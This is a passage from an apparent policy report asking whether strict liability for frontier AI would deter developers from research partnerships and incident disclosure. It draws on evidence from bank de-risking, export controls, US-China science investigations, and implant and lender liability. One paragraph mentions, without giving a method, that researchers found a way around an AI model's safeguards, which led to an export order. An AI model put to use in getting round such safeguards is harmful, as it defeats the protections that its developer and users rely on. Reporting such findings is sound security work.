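The consequences were also milder than many people had predicted. Between 2011 and 2019, the number of payment messages rose about 45% and their value about 22%, even as correspondents disappeared. Vanuatu lost 58% of its foreign counterparties, but the value of its payments rose 65%. The average cost of sending $200 abroad fell from about 9.5% in 2009 to 7.2% at the end of 2017. We can't tell from these figures how much faster payments would have grown if the correspondents had stayed, and the averages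 hide losses in some places, including a fall in payment value in every Caribbean offshore center in the data.

Nance and Tsingou go further. They think large banks used their control of the payment network as leverage, dropping clients to press governments for looser rules. They infer this from how modest the effects were compared with the dire predictions, and from how quickly officials took up the banks' complaint, rather than from evidence of what bankers planned.

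*Do Banks Profit from Failing to Control Money Laundering?* (Ferwerda and Zwiers, 2022) tested whether fines hurt the banks that receive them, as they should if banks fear fines. It covered 713 penalties, worth $227 billion, that 36 international banks received between 2006 and 2019. Larger fines generally went with lower profits, but larger fines for weak money-laundering controls went with slightly higher after-tax profits and faster growth in deposits. Fines for sanctions violations had no clear effect on profits.

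Ferwerda and Zwiers suggest that fines for weak controls may be too low, or may even help money launderers find banks with weak controls. They couldn't test these explanations, and their method for ruling out reverse causation was statistically weak. They also measured what happened to large banks after a fine, so their figures would not reflect how a small bank acts when it fears losing its license, or how a compliance officer acts when she fears losing her job.

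Banks can also be overcautious when the law explicitly allows simpler checks. South Africa let banks use simpler identity checks for a basic account meant for people on low incomes, yet many banks kept the full checks. In 2011 researchers interviewed the banks' compliance officers, then discussed the results with them and with regulators at two workshops. *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* (de Koker and Casanovas, 2024) reviews the 14 reasons they found. One was fear of penalties, including personal penalties for the officers. Others were unclear rules, a belief that supervisors would not tolerate mistakes, the expense of changing computer systems, and an expectation that the law would soon become stricter. The study can't show which reasons mattered most, but several would remain if fines were low.

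The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because compliance affects profit. Suppose a correspondent account earns a New York bank $50,000 a year before the cost of checking the respondent's payments. If the checks cost $40,000, the bank keeps the account. If regulators then expect checks that cost $60,000, the bank closes it and can truthfully say that it was unprofitable. The bank would also close the account if the checks still cost $40,000 but there was a 0.01% yearly chance of a $1 billion penalty, which adds an expected cost of $100,000 a year. Even with both changes, the bank would keep an account that earned $5 million.

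Penalties and the checks they prompted probably pushed banks to end relationships, but mainly ones that were barely worth keeping after the financial crisis. Strict liability was at most a small part of the pressure. Banks worried more about the size of penalties, the cost of checks and the unpredictability of their supervisors.

### Reports that hide the important ones

The same penalties that led banks to withdraw from risky clients also led them to report too much to the government, rather than too little. The economist Takáts explained why in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank monitors transactions and judges how likely each one is to be money laundering. The government can't see that judgment, only whether the bank filed a report, and it fines the bank if an unreported transaction turns out to be laundering.

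Suppose each report costs the bank $500 in staff time. The bank has 100 transactions that each have a 20% chance of being laundering and 10,000 that each have a 0.1% chance. For simplicity, suppose every case of laundering is eventually discovered.

| Fine for each missed case | Reports filed | Expected laundering cases among them | Cases found if investigators can check 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
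| $10,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| $1 million | 10,100 | 30 | 0.3 |

With a fine of $10,000, a weak case carries an expected fine of $10, so the bank reports only the 100 strong ones. With a fine of $1 million, each weak case carries an expected fine of $1,000, so the bank reports those too, because a report is cheaper at $500. The government then receives reports on all 30 expected cases instead of 20, but it can't tell which reports the bank takes seriously. If the government can investigate only 100 reports, it will probably find nothing. If a bank reported every transaction, the government would learn no more than if it reported none, and the bank would have no reason to pay for careful monitoring.

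Takáts found that the American evidence fitted the model, and he proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of slightly more than $500 would stop the bank from filing the 10,000 weak reports. The excess reporting depends on a strict rule, under which the bank is fined for missed laundering even if its decision not to report was reasonable. A regulator that excused reasonable decisions would weaken the incentive to over-report, but only if banks trusted it to do so.

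Some banks told GAO they had filed reports defensively, to avoid criticism from examiners rather than because they thought the activity was suspicious. In 2016, border branches filed on average about two and a half times as many reports as branches in comparable high-risk counties elsewhere, though GAO's figures can't show how many were defensive.

Defensive reports can also lead banks to close customers' accounts. Three of the 19 border banks GAO interviewed generally closed an account automatically after a set number of reports, ranging from one to four. A produce importer whose Mexican suppliers withdraw their payments in cash to pay farm workers could therefore lose her account because her bank filed reports to protect itself from its examiner.

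### Protections and reassurance

American law gives suspicious-activity reports unusually strong protection. Customers can't sue a bank or its staff for filing one, although courts have disagreed about whether the bank must have acted in good faith. The report is also confidential, so the bank may not tell the customer about it or hand it over in a civil lawsuit, but the underlying transaction records remain open to discovery. These protections remove one reason for banks to stay silent, but customers reported by mistake have no claim and may never learn what happened.

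The safe harbor does not protect a bank that fails to file a report. A bank therefore risks much less by reporting too much than by reporting too little, which leads to the over-reporting known as "crying wolf". A safe harbor for reports encourages disclosure, but it can make defensive reporting worse unless the penalty for an honest omission is also modest.

Banks can also warn each other. A launderer may split money among three banks so that none sees enough to become suspicious. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 protects financial institutions from civil liability when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Both institutions must register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), keep the information secure, and use it only for permitted purposes, such as deciding whether to file a report or keep an account.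 Participation is voluntary, and a registered bank may decline any request, so the number of registrations is a poor measure of how much banks share.

FinCEN issued guidance on the scope of section 314(b) in 2009 and again in 2020, when it explained that banks need not identify a specific crime before they share information. It was still explaining this 19 years after the law passed, which suggests that uncertainty had discouraged some banks from relying on the protection. The law doesn't allow banks to share the suspicious-activity reports themselves. It also covers only institutions under American anti-money-laundering rules, so it wouldn't protect an exchange between the New York bank and the Samoan one. Sharing can also spread de-risking, because one bank's warning may lead several others to close the same customer's accounts.

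Officials first tried to stop de-risking by reassuring banks. *Who's driving the ship?* (Nance and Tsingou, 2020) describes 2014 speeches in which Curry and a senior British regulator told banks to judge customers individually. FATF criticized wholesale closures the same year. International bodies then adopted a plan to study the decline, clarify what supervisors expected, help the affected countries improve their controls, and make foreign banks easier to check (*Closing the loop*, 2020).

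The US Treasury added in August 2016 that the heaviest penalties had followed sustained or intentional violations. But the law firm Steptoe pointed out that, under the same statement, banks might still have to investigate their respondent banks' customers in circumstances it did not define. De Koker and Casanovas think such statements had little effect because huge fines continued. Banks also risked a penalty for keeping a bad customer but almost nothing for dropping a good one, because supervisors rarely asked them to justify a refusal.

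The Treasury's 2023 de-risking strategy identified profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions, and listed compliance costs and unclear supervision among the things that reduce it. It recommended more consistent examinations and a study of longer notice periods before banks close accounts. It did not pursue a right to a bank account, which would have made it harder for banks to refuse customers.

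Changes in 2025 addressed some of these problems. In February FATF revised its standards to require countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where risks are low. In August an executive order directed American regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a ground for criticizing banks' choice of customers. In October FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that they need not file a report merely because a transaction is close to the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash, and need not document every decision not to file. Permission to do less may not be enough, as the South African banks showed. There is also no good measure of the results yet. A BIS speech in November 2025 still described the retreat of correspondent banks as global, but used data that ended in 2022.

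### What carries over to AI companies

Banking is good evidence that a company will drop a partner that brings it little money and some legal risk, even if the partner has done nothing wrong and the company could manage the risk. It gives little reason to think that companies will leave profitable businesses. HSBC and BNP Paribas remained large international banks after their penalties, and the largest banks that gave GAO figures closed less than half a percent of accounts because of money-laundering risk. This suggests that frontier developers would give up free research partnerships before paying customers.

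Some AI partners are worth more to a developer than a respondent bank is to its correspondent. An outside evaluator can reduce a developer's legal risk as well as add to it, whereas the Samoan bank only adds to the New York bank's. The banking comparison therefore fits partners who adapt or study a model for their own purposes better than those who test it on the developer's behalf.

Substitutes may be harder to find in AI than in banking. Rice and von Peter estimated that in about three quarters of country pairs, a bank without a direct link could still send money through a single third country, which helps explain why payments kept growing. Customers who lose access to banks often have alternatives too, though GAO (2018) told Congress that these are generally less transparent. But a research institute that loses access to one developer's unreleased model can't reach that model through another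 developer. It could study an openly available model instead, but the results might not apply to the model it was worried about.

AI developers would over-report as banks do only under certain rules. A bank's report usually concerns a customer's misconduct, the bank has immunity for filing it, and the customer's lawyers can't obtain it. A developer's incident report concerns its own product, so liability alone would discourage the developer from reporting. Regulators could expect many trivial reports if they combined heavy fines for unreported incidents with strong legal protection for the reports, as American banking law does.

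Banks also differ from AI developers in how they are supervised. Examiners visit banks regularly and can criticize a particular customer relationship, and much of the caution GAO recorded was meant to satisfy them. Courts deal with an AI developer's partnerships only after someone has been hurt. A lawsuit is a more remote threat than an examiner's criticism, but a developer has no examiner to tell it in advance that a joint project is acceptable. If the project earns nothing, even a small doubt may lead the developer's lawyers to refuse it.

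## Export controls: technical cooperation with foreign partners

American companies that want to share technology with foreigners can ask for permission in advance. The Commerce Department decides which exports need a license and can authorize a whole class of exchanges with a single rule. Export law combines strict liability with the kind of advance approval that AI developers lack for joint projects. It also governs some of the cross-border research that critics of strict liability worry about.

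### Sharing knowledge as an export

US export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. An engineer who emails controlled chip designs to a colleague in Shanghai has exported them to China. Explaining the designs to a Chinese citizen at the next desk in California generally also counts as an export to China, known as a deemed export, unless that person is a US permanent resident. The rules exclude published information and most research that scientists intend to publish. A company can therefore share a published AI safety paper with people in any country, but it may need a license to share an unpublished method for making its model safer, depending on the technology and the recipient.

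Criminal penalties require intent, as eCustoms' *US Export Penalties* explains, but a company can owe civil penalties for an accidental violation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity* describes an exporter that sent 74 shipments to a company on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that Americans may not supply without a license. The exporter knew about the requirement and screened its transactions, but a data entry error let the shipments through. Another company had to pay $1.7 million for sales it didn't know needed a license, according to the firm's *$1.7 Million Penalty for Export Violations*. That company had no formal compliance policy, so it might have been liable under a negligence rule too.

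At the time of the case involving 74 shipments, the maximum civil penalty was $364,992 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A free research exchange has no price, so the fixed amount would apply. Fifty unlicensed disclosures could cost a developer about $18 million, which is little for a company that spends billions on computing. But the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces the rules, can also ban a violator from exporting anything the rules cover and forbid other companies to take part in those exports. A ban would hurt a developer with customers around the world far more than the fine.

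### Huawei and the engineers

On May 16, 2019, the Commerce Department put the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. The engineering society IEEE (2019) issued its first statement on the listing six days later and barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers submitted to its journals. IEEE feared "severe legal implications" if they continued, according to TechNode's *Science publisher IEEE raises ban on Huawei employees after protest* (2019). Reviewers read papers before publication, so IEEE had some reason to wonder whether sending one to Huawei counted as an export.

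Chinese scientists protested, and the China Computer Federation said it would suspend its dealings with IEEE, as Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees* reports. IEEE asked the US government to clarify the rules. The government answered that export controls did not apply to IEEE's publishing, and on June 2 IEEE let Huawei's employees return, according to South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees*. The exclusion, which the law had never required, had lasted less than two weeks. IEEE probably saw little harm in dropping a few reviewers until the protests began, so the protests may also have contributed to the reversal.

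Technical standards were a harder problem. Engineers from competing companies meet to agree on details such as how a phone connects to a 5G network, and their proposals can reveal unpublished technology. Huawei took part in many of the organizations that write these standards. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Permits Sharing of Controlled Technology with Huawei* (2020) describes how Huawei's placement on the Entity List made this work difficult for American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Release of “Technology” to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) that Huawei kept participating, so it would have more influence over the standards if American engineers stayed silent.

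The Commerce Department took 13 months to respond. In June 2020, at the request of technology and telecom companies, it issued a rule allowing Americans to release certain technology to Huawei and its affiliates without a license when developing standards (*U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting*, 2020). But according to HSToday, companies told the department that they were still unsure whether they could work in organizations that included listed companies. If an American engineer presented a proposal at a meeting attended by Huawei and another listed Chinese company, the rule covered her disclosure to Huawei but not to the other company.

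In September 2022 the department extended the authorization to other organizations on the Entity List and included some software. NIST, the US standards agency, described the rule as a response to concerns about sharing "low-level technology" for legitimate standards work. According to JD Supra, the department said it aimed to keep compliance worries from holding back American participation. More sensitive technology still needed a license.

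The evidence that American participation fell is weak. Companies complained and the government changed the rules twice, but there seem to be no published counts of Americans attending meetings or submitting proposals before and after the listing. Companies that wanted looser rules also had a reason to exaggerate the damage. The evidence that participation later recovered is even weaker. The first authorization left companies unsure, and we don't know how many returned after the second.

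A written answer probably restored IEEE's peer review quickly because it covered everything IEEE wanted to do and came from the government that could have punished IEEE. Standards work needed two rules and more than three years, largely because the first rule didn't cover everyone taking part. AI developers that feared lawsuits would have a harder time getting such reassurance, because a regulator can promise not to impose its own penalties but can't stop injured people from suing unless a statute gives it that power.

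### Scientists under investigation

Publication records are a much better measure of what happens when cooperating with foreigners becomes legally dangerous. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, asked universities to investigate scientists' undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known investigations involved at least 214 scientists, and 90% concerned money or activities in China. The Justice Department launched its China Initiative in November 2018 to stop economic espionage, but many of its cases concerned researchers who had failed to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications.

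Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, measured the effect on American life scientists. They compared 35,140 who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had published with colleagues in other foreign countries but not in China, and checked whether the difference between the groups changed after 2018. The scientists with Chinese collaborators published 2.1% fewer biomedical papers than the other group's trend would predict, and citations of their papers fell by about 10%. Jia and colleagues couldn't tell whether citations fell because the research got worse or because other scientists became less willing to cite it.

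There is good evidence that the investigations caused the decline. The two groups followed similar trends before 2018 and diverged in 2019, before the pandemic. The decline was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and on work with China. Still, two of the three years after the investigations began were pandemic years, when work with China may have suffered more than work with other countries.

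The decline was about as large at universities with no publicly reported investigations as at those with them, which suggests that scientists who were not under investigation also became more cautious. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Some said they could legally continue, but that any reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny. Some of the harm came from lost resources rather than fear. Two of the scientists had lost their NIH funding for several years, and others had lost access to students and laboratories in China.

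Researchers in China suffered too. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared 23,662 Chinese researchers who had worked closely with Americans but not Europeans with 17,858 who had worked closely with Europeans but not Americans. Relative to the second group, the first group's citations fell by 6% after 2018 and its papers in top journals by about 9%. These researchers found new co-authors outside the United States, but the average quality of their co-authors declined. The estimates cover all the American restrictions introduced in 2018, including the NIH investigations. A similarly designed study found a considerably smaller effect.

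New partnerships were the most vulnerable. Aghion and colleagues found that the chance of publishing with a new or recent American co-author in a given year fell by 1.8 percentage points from 24.5%, while the chance of publishing with a longtime American co-author rose by 1.5 points. Researchers seem to have kept working with people they already trusted. If AI companies behave the same way, counting the partnerships they end will understate the effect of liability, because liability will also stop them from starting new ones.

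In a 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at leading American universities, which Aghion and colleagues cite, 16% of those who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration there earlier than planned. The most common reason, given by 61% of this group, was that they wanted to distance themselves from Chinese collaborators because of the China Initiative.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 65% worried about collaborating with China. Of the 445 who wanted to avoid applying for federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. The sample was not random, and Xie and colleagues warn that who responded and how they answered may have exaggerated the harm. Two earlier surveys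 produced similar results.

Those 84% feared something close to strict liability, although prosecutors must prove that a person knew a statement was false to convict them of making it. But an accusation could still badly harm an innocent scientist. Police arrested Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed, and a year later prosecutors dropped all the charges. Careful people may therefore withdraw from collaboration even under a fault-based rule if they expect an accusation alone to ruin them.

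These studies don't measure how companies respond to civil liability. A scientist facing prosecution may lose her job and her freedom, while a company can treat a civil penalty as a business cost, so companies seem likely to react less strongly than the scientists did. But the scientists also had strong reasons to continue collaborating, because some depended on laboratories and students in China for their best work. An AI developer usually gives up much less by refusing a joint safety project, so it might withdraw in response to a smaller threat.

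The government was late to reassure researchers. The Justice Department dropped the China Initiative's name in early 2022. In 2024 the NIH's director acknowledged that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers, and promised to work with universities on guidelines. Some scientists were unconvinced, according to *Pandora's Box*. Technical research collaboration between the United States and China had already peaked in 2019, according to The Strategist, an Australian policy publication, although the United States remained China's largest research partner.

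### AI safety work between countries

American and Chinese academics still work together on AI safety. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often wrote AI safety papers with Americans, and it has stayed ahead. Most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. Researchers intend to publish most of this work, so much of it falls outside export rules. That exclusion does not extend to access to a company's unreleased model.

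Governments exchange much less. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries as of mid-2026.

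Talks resumed after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries now had a regular dialogue, and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, point out that the proposed system has no role for private companies. This is a serious gap, since the company running a model will often be the first to learn of an incident. The presidents' summit later that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The two countries also hold unofficial meetings. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes a dialogue on AI and national security that one American participant has been part of for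 seven years.

American allies cooperate more closely. The US and British AI safety institutes have tested models together, and in November 2024 several countries formed an International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share research and improve testing. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, regret that the network excluded China. Companies make a similar distinction. Through one project, Anthropic lets selected organizations use its Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. By July 2026 the project had reached 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

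In June 2026 export law also cut off US allies from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving the models to any foreign person, even its own employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic responded by shutting off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The British government lobbied the White House for an exemption (Ingham, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*, 2026). Security experts complained that the order put defenders at a disadvantage (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*).

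MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's account, in which the government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Other companies may conclude that a developer can lose its foreign customers, and temporarily even its American ones, after a flaw is reported. That would discourage disclosure even without any threat of a lawsuit.

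On June 30, after 18 days, the department told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a license for either model, "including deemed export" (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 began to return, but Anthropic said only that it could release Mythos 5 to US organizations. In mid-July, MacCarthy and Schonander still described Mythos 5 as restricted to approved American users, so withdrawing the license requirement did not immediately give foreign partners access to the stronger model.

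### Where liability ranks

People involved in US-China cooperation on AI safety mostly talk about obstacles other than liability. Lim and Kok's interviewees emphasize mistrust and competition. Asia Society says neither government has an institution with both the expertise to evaluate advanced models and the authority to make decisions about them. Bucknall and colleagues discuss four risks, none of which is liability to accident victims: joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They say universities may ask researchers to check partners against sanctions lists and to consult the government's list of controlled technologies.

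Security and export law therefore rank well above liability in these accounts. But the accounts come mostly from academics, former officials and policy analysts, not company lawyers deciding whether to approve a project. None of these people could have seen the effects of a strict liability law for frontier AI, because no such law was in force. The fact that they don't mention liability is good evidence that it isn't the main obstacle today, but weak evidence about what such a law would do.

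Strict liability would probably have little effect on cooperation between American developers and Chinese institutions on unreleased models, because security concerns and export controls already prevent most of it. It could matter more for work with Britain or other allies, where governments usually want the cooperation and a developer's own lawyers may decide whether it goes ahead.

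## Implant materials and polluted land: suppliers and lenders who withdrew

Lawsuits from injured people, not government penalties, drove many suppliers of medical implant materials out of the market in the early 1990s. Congress exempted these suppliers from most such suits in 1998. In 1996 it had exempted banks that lent against polluted land from liability for the pollution, after bankers complained that a court ruling had made such loans too risky.

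### Five cents' worth of Teflon

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of implants for the jaw joint. Surgeons liked the product at first, but after several years they noticed that implants were breaking up and patients were losing bone. The implants harmed thousands of patients, according to *Propast-Teflon Jaw Implants and FDA Review Standards for Medical Device*. In January 1990 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Vitek to warn surgeons against using them, and in June Vitek filed for bankruptcy.

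The implants contained Teflon from DuPont, which could still pay damages. *When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) counts 651 lawsuits against DuPont, involving 1,605 patients and spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of Teflon, and DuPont's total sales for the implants were a few thousand dollars, or less than $100 according to Bexis (2008), who blogs about drug and device law.

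Strict liability explains little of the suppliers' withdrawal. American product liability is often called strict, but plaintiffs must usually show that a product was defective, and the test for a bad design or warning is close to negligence. Courts also generally didn't hold a supplier of sound raw material liable for what its customer made from it. DuPont had told implant makers that it didn't make its materials for medical use and that they had to rely on their own medical judgment. Suppliers feared the cost of defending themselves, though a draft of the White House's *Statement of the President* (1998) on the exemption acknowledged that they had never been found liable.

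For about 30 years, the large chemical companies had a policy of not withholding materials from medicine. DuPont then refused to supply makers of permanent implants (devices that stay in the body for more than 30 days). Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying them in 1992, as lawsuits over silicone breast implants spread. In a survey for the implant makers' trade association, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. The association had an interest in alarming Congress, but the evidence that the large suppliers withdrew doesn't come from its survey.

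Suppliers' revenue from implants was only 0.005% of their revenue from other industries. A company with $10 billion in other sales would receive about $500,000 a year from implants. DuPont's legal bills averaged about $4 million a year, equal to about eight years of that implant revenue.

Suppliers could have raised their prices, but only up to a point, as Galasso and Luo show with a simple model. If the material costs nothing to produce and no implant maker will pay more than $1 a unit, a supplier without liability charges 50 cents and sells to half the possible buyers. If each unit also carries an expected legal cost of 40 cents, the best price is 70 cents, and only 30% of possible buyers will pay it. Once the expected legal cost exceeds $1, no buyer will pay enough to cover it, so the supplier stops selling to implant makers but keeps selling the same material to carmakers and textile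 companies.

Some suppliers stayed but required implant makers to promise to cover the suppliers' legal costs and to prove that they had the insurance and assets to do so. Such a promise from a company like Vitek would have been worthless after it went bankrupt. Negotiating one with every small customer also cost a lot relative to the profit on the sales, and after 1990 suppliers and implant makers could hardly agree on how risky those sales were.

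### The fall in implant patents

If suppliers withdrew because of jaw and breast implants, makers of heart valves and artificial hips should have suffered too. Galasso and Luo tested this with 46,645 American medical-device patents that companies applied for from 1985 to 1995. They classed a narrow patent-office category as an implant category if at least 80% of its patents concerned implants, and compared those categories with all other medical devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the results would not simply reflect the failure of those products.

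After 1990, the average implant category had 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 that the trend in other devices would predict, a shortfall of 36%. Implants and other devices had followed similar trends before 1990. The gap grew as more suppliers left, reaching about 0.9 patents a year by 1995.

Implant makers might also have cut research because they feared being sued themselves, or because patients had become wary of implants. Galasso and Luo compared American companies with foreign ones, which faced the same courts and patients when they sold in the United States but could more easily buy materials from suppliers elsewhere. Implant patents by American companies fell significantly compared with those by foreign companies. Hospital records also showed no significant drop in implant operations compared with other operations. This is strong evidence that the loss of suppliers caused much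 of the decline in patents, though fear of direct lawsuits may have added to it.

Galasso and Luo estimate that at most 17% of the decline came from companies moving their research to other devices. Applications to the FDA for new high-risk implants also fell, by about half in their preferred estimate, which is less precise than the one for patents. The decline affected companies of every size, but the six largest lost less than the others, probably because they could offer suppliers better insurance or buy materials abroad.

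The suppliers' own research did not decline, as measured by patents on the polymers used in implants and by DuPont's patents, because demand from other industries still paid for it. Implant makers and patients bore the loss. Galasso and Luo put it at $4.1 billion a year or more, using later estimates of what an additional device is worth. They call the calculation illustrative, and it doesn't fully subtract the injuries that the missing devices would have caused.

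### The 1998 exemption

Congress passed the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act* in August 1998. Under the Act, a supplier that only sold raw materials or parts for an implant can ask a court to dismiss it from a suit before it has spent years on its defense. It loses this protection if it also made or sold the implant, or if its materials didn't meet the specifications it had agreed to. MD+DI's *Good News About Biomaterials, But* (1998) notes that negligence by the supplier also matters. A court can bring a negligent supplier back into the case after a judgment, for example if the victim is unlikely to collect in full from the other defendants.

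After four or five years, implant patents had returned to their earlier level relative to other device patents. Galasso and Luo are cautious about crediting the Act, because the difference between the periods before and after it was only marginally significant, and implant makers had meanwhile found other materials and offered suppliers stronger guarantees. Implant patents never rose above their old trend to make up for the shortfall, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than delayed.

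In the Act's first 18 years, suppliers invoked it in only five cases and won all of them. That may mean plaintiffs had stopped suing suppliers, but some companies didn't know about the protection, so it couldn't reassure them. Bexis wrote about the Act in 2008 because an experienced in-house lawyer at a drug or device company had never heard of it.

The Act removed claims that injured patients could have brought against suppliers, and it set up no fund to replace them. It covered every suit filed after it passed, even if the injury had happened years earlier. Many of these claims were probably weak, since DuPont had won every trial, but weak claims can still produce settlements. Patients whose implant maker had gone bankrupt lost the most, because a supplier might be the only defendant with money. Congress excluded the silicone in breast implants, so patients with those implants could still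 sue the silicone suppliers.

### Companies whose main business is at risk

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied manufacturers rather than their suppliers. They compared large American companies in the 1980s and found that those with higher liability costs generally spent more on developing products. At the average level of liability, it raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%. Liability can encourage research because a safer design reduces future claims. At very high levels, however, it reduced research because some products were no longer worth developing.

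In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, "very high" describes a company's liability costs for bodily injuries relative to its sales. A $1 billion judgment could therefore ruin a start-up but be modest for a large AI developer. In the mid-1980s, ten industry groups were at or near the point where more liability would start to reduce research. Viscusi warns that cause and effect are hard to separate, because companies that develop many new products may attract more lawsuits. That would make liability look better for research than it is.

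DuPont's case fits this pattern if we consider the implant business separately. DuPont's legal costs were thousands of times its sales to Vitek but tiny compared with its total sales. It gave up the implant business and kept its research program.

Manufacturers behave differently when they are sued themselves. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020, a period with 37 large groups of lawsuits. During litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, the companies being sued were about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new product in the category at issue. Their other products were unaffected, their patenting didn't slow, and new products returned soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

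Legal caution may explain some of the delay. A jury may see a redesign as a sign that the original product was defective, so lawyers advise companies to think carefully before changing a product during a lawsuit. For the same reason, an AI developer might hesitate to announce a new safeguard just after an accident.

Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept reports of injuries and malfunctions for about 100 kinds of device in a non-public database, while it published most other reports. Galasso and Luo's 2024 study also found that the availability of public reports substantially affected how likely companies were to be sued. Lawyers evidently use such reports to find cases. This supports the fear that disclosing AI incidents would bring lawsuits, but it also means that secrecy kept some injured patients from learning that they might have a claim.

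### Lenders and polluted land

The Superfund law of 1980 makes companies connected with abandoned waste sites pay to clean them up. Liability is strict and covers even dumping that was legal at the time. It is also joint and several when the harm can't reasonably be divided, so a company that sent one truckload of chemicals to a dump may have to pay to clean up the whole dump.

The original law exempted lenders from liability as owners if they held property only as security for a loan and didn't participate in managing it, but it didn't define participation. In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), a federal appeals court heard a case against a lender to a bankrupt cloth-printing company in Georgia. The lender had hired contractors to auction and remove the company's equipment. Federal officials later found about 700 drums of toxic chemicals and a large amount of asbestos at the plant,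 spent almost $400,000 on the cleanup, and sued the lender.

The court ruled that a lender could be liable if it was so involved in a borrower's finances that it could have influenced how the borrower disposed of waste, even if it never did. Banks commonly reserve the right to inspect a borrower's property or approve large expenses, and the ruling left them unsure whether those rights made them liable. The court expected its ruling to encourage lenders to investigate a borrower's waste practices before making a loan. But a bank that investigated and then demanded changes might look more like a manager than one that did neither. Another appeals court ruled the same year that a lender had to actually take part in management to be liable, so lenders faced an uncertain standard as well as strict liability.

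Suppose a bank lends $300,000 to a metal-plating shop and expects to earn $6,000 a year after its costs. If the shop fails, the bank normally loses at most the loan. If the bank could also owe $5 million for a cleanup, even a 0.2% yearly chance of that would cost it $10,000 a year on average, more than the loan earns. A higher interest rate might cover the risk, but it would also drive away borrowers with clean land unless the bank paid to inspect each property carefully.

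In an American Bankers Association survey of small banks in the early 1990s, roughly six in ten said they had turned down borrowers because of possible environmental liability, and nearly half said they had stopped lending to certain kinds of business. Gas stations and dry cleaners were typical of the businesses that worried lenders.

This evidence is much weaker than Galasso and Luo's. The association was lobbying for an exemption, and the survey counted a bank that had refused one loan the same as a bank that had refused hundreds. It also couldn't show whether the rejected borrowers found money elsewhere. Banks had less to lend in the early 1990s, when the country was in recession and many banks had lost money on real estate. Most importantly, a bank has good reason to refuse polluted land as security even if it can't be held liable for the cleanup, because the land may be worthless and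 the cleanup cost may bankrupt the borrower. To isolate the effect of lender liability, a study would have to compare similar borrowers under the two appeals courts' different rules, or before and after the exemption.

In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to reassure lenders with a rule that defined what they could do without becoming liable. A court struck it down in 1994 because the agency had no authority to decide who was liable under the law. The agency could promise not to sue, but other companies could still demand that a lender share their cleanup costs.

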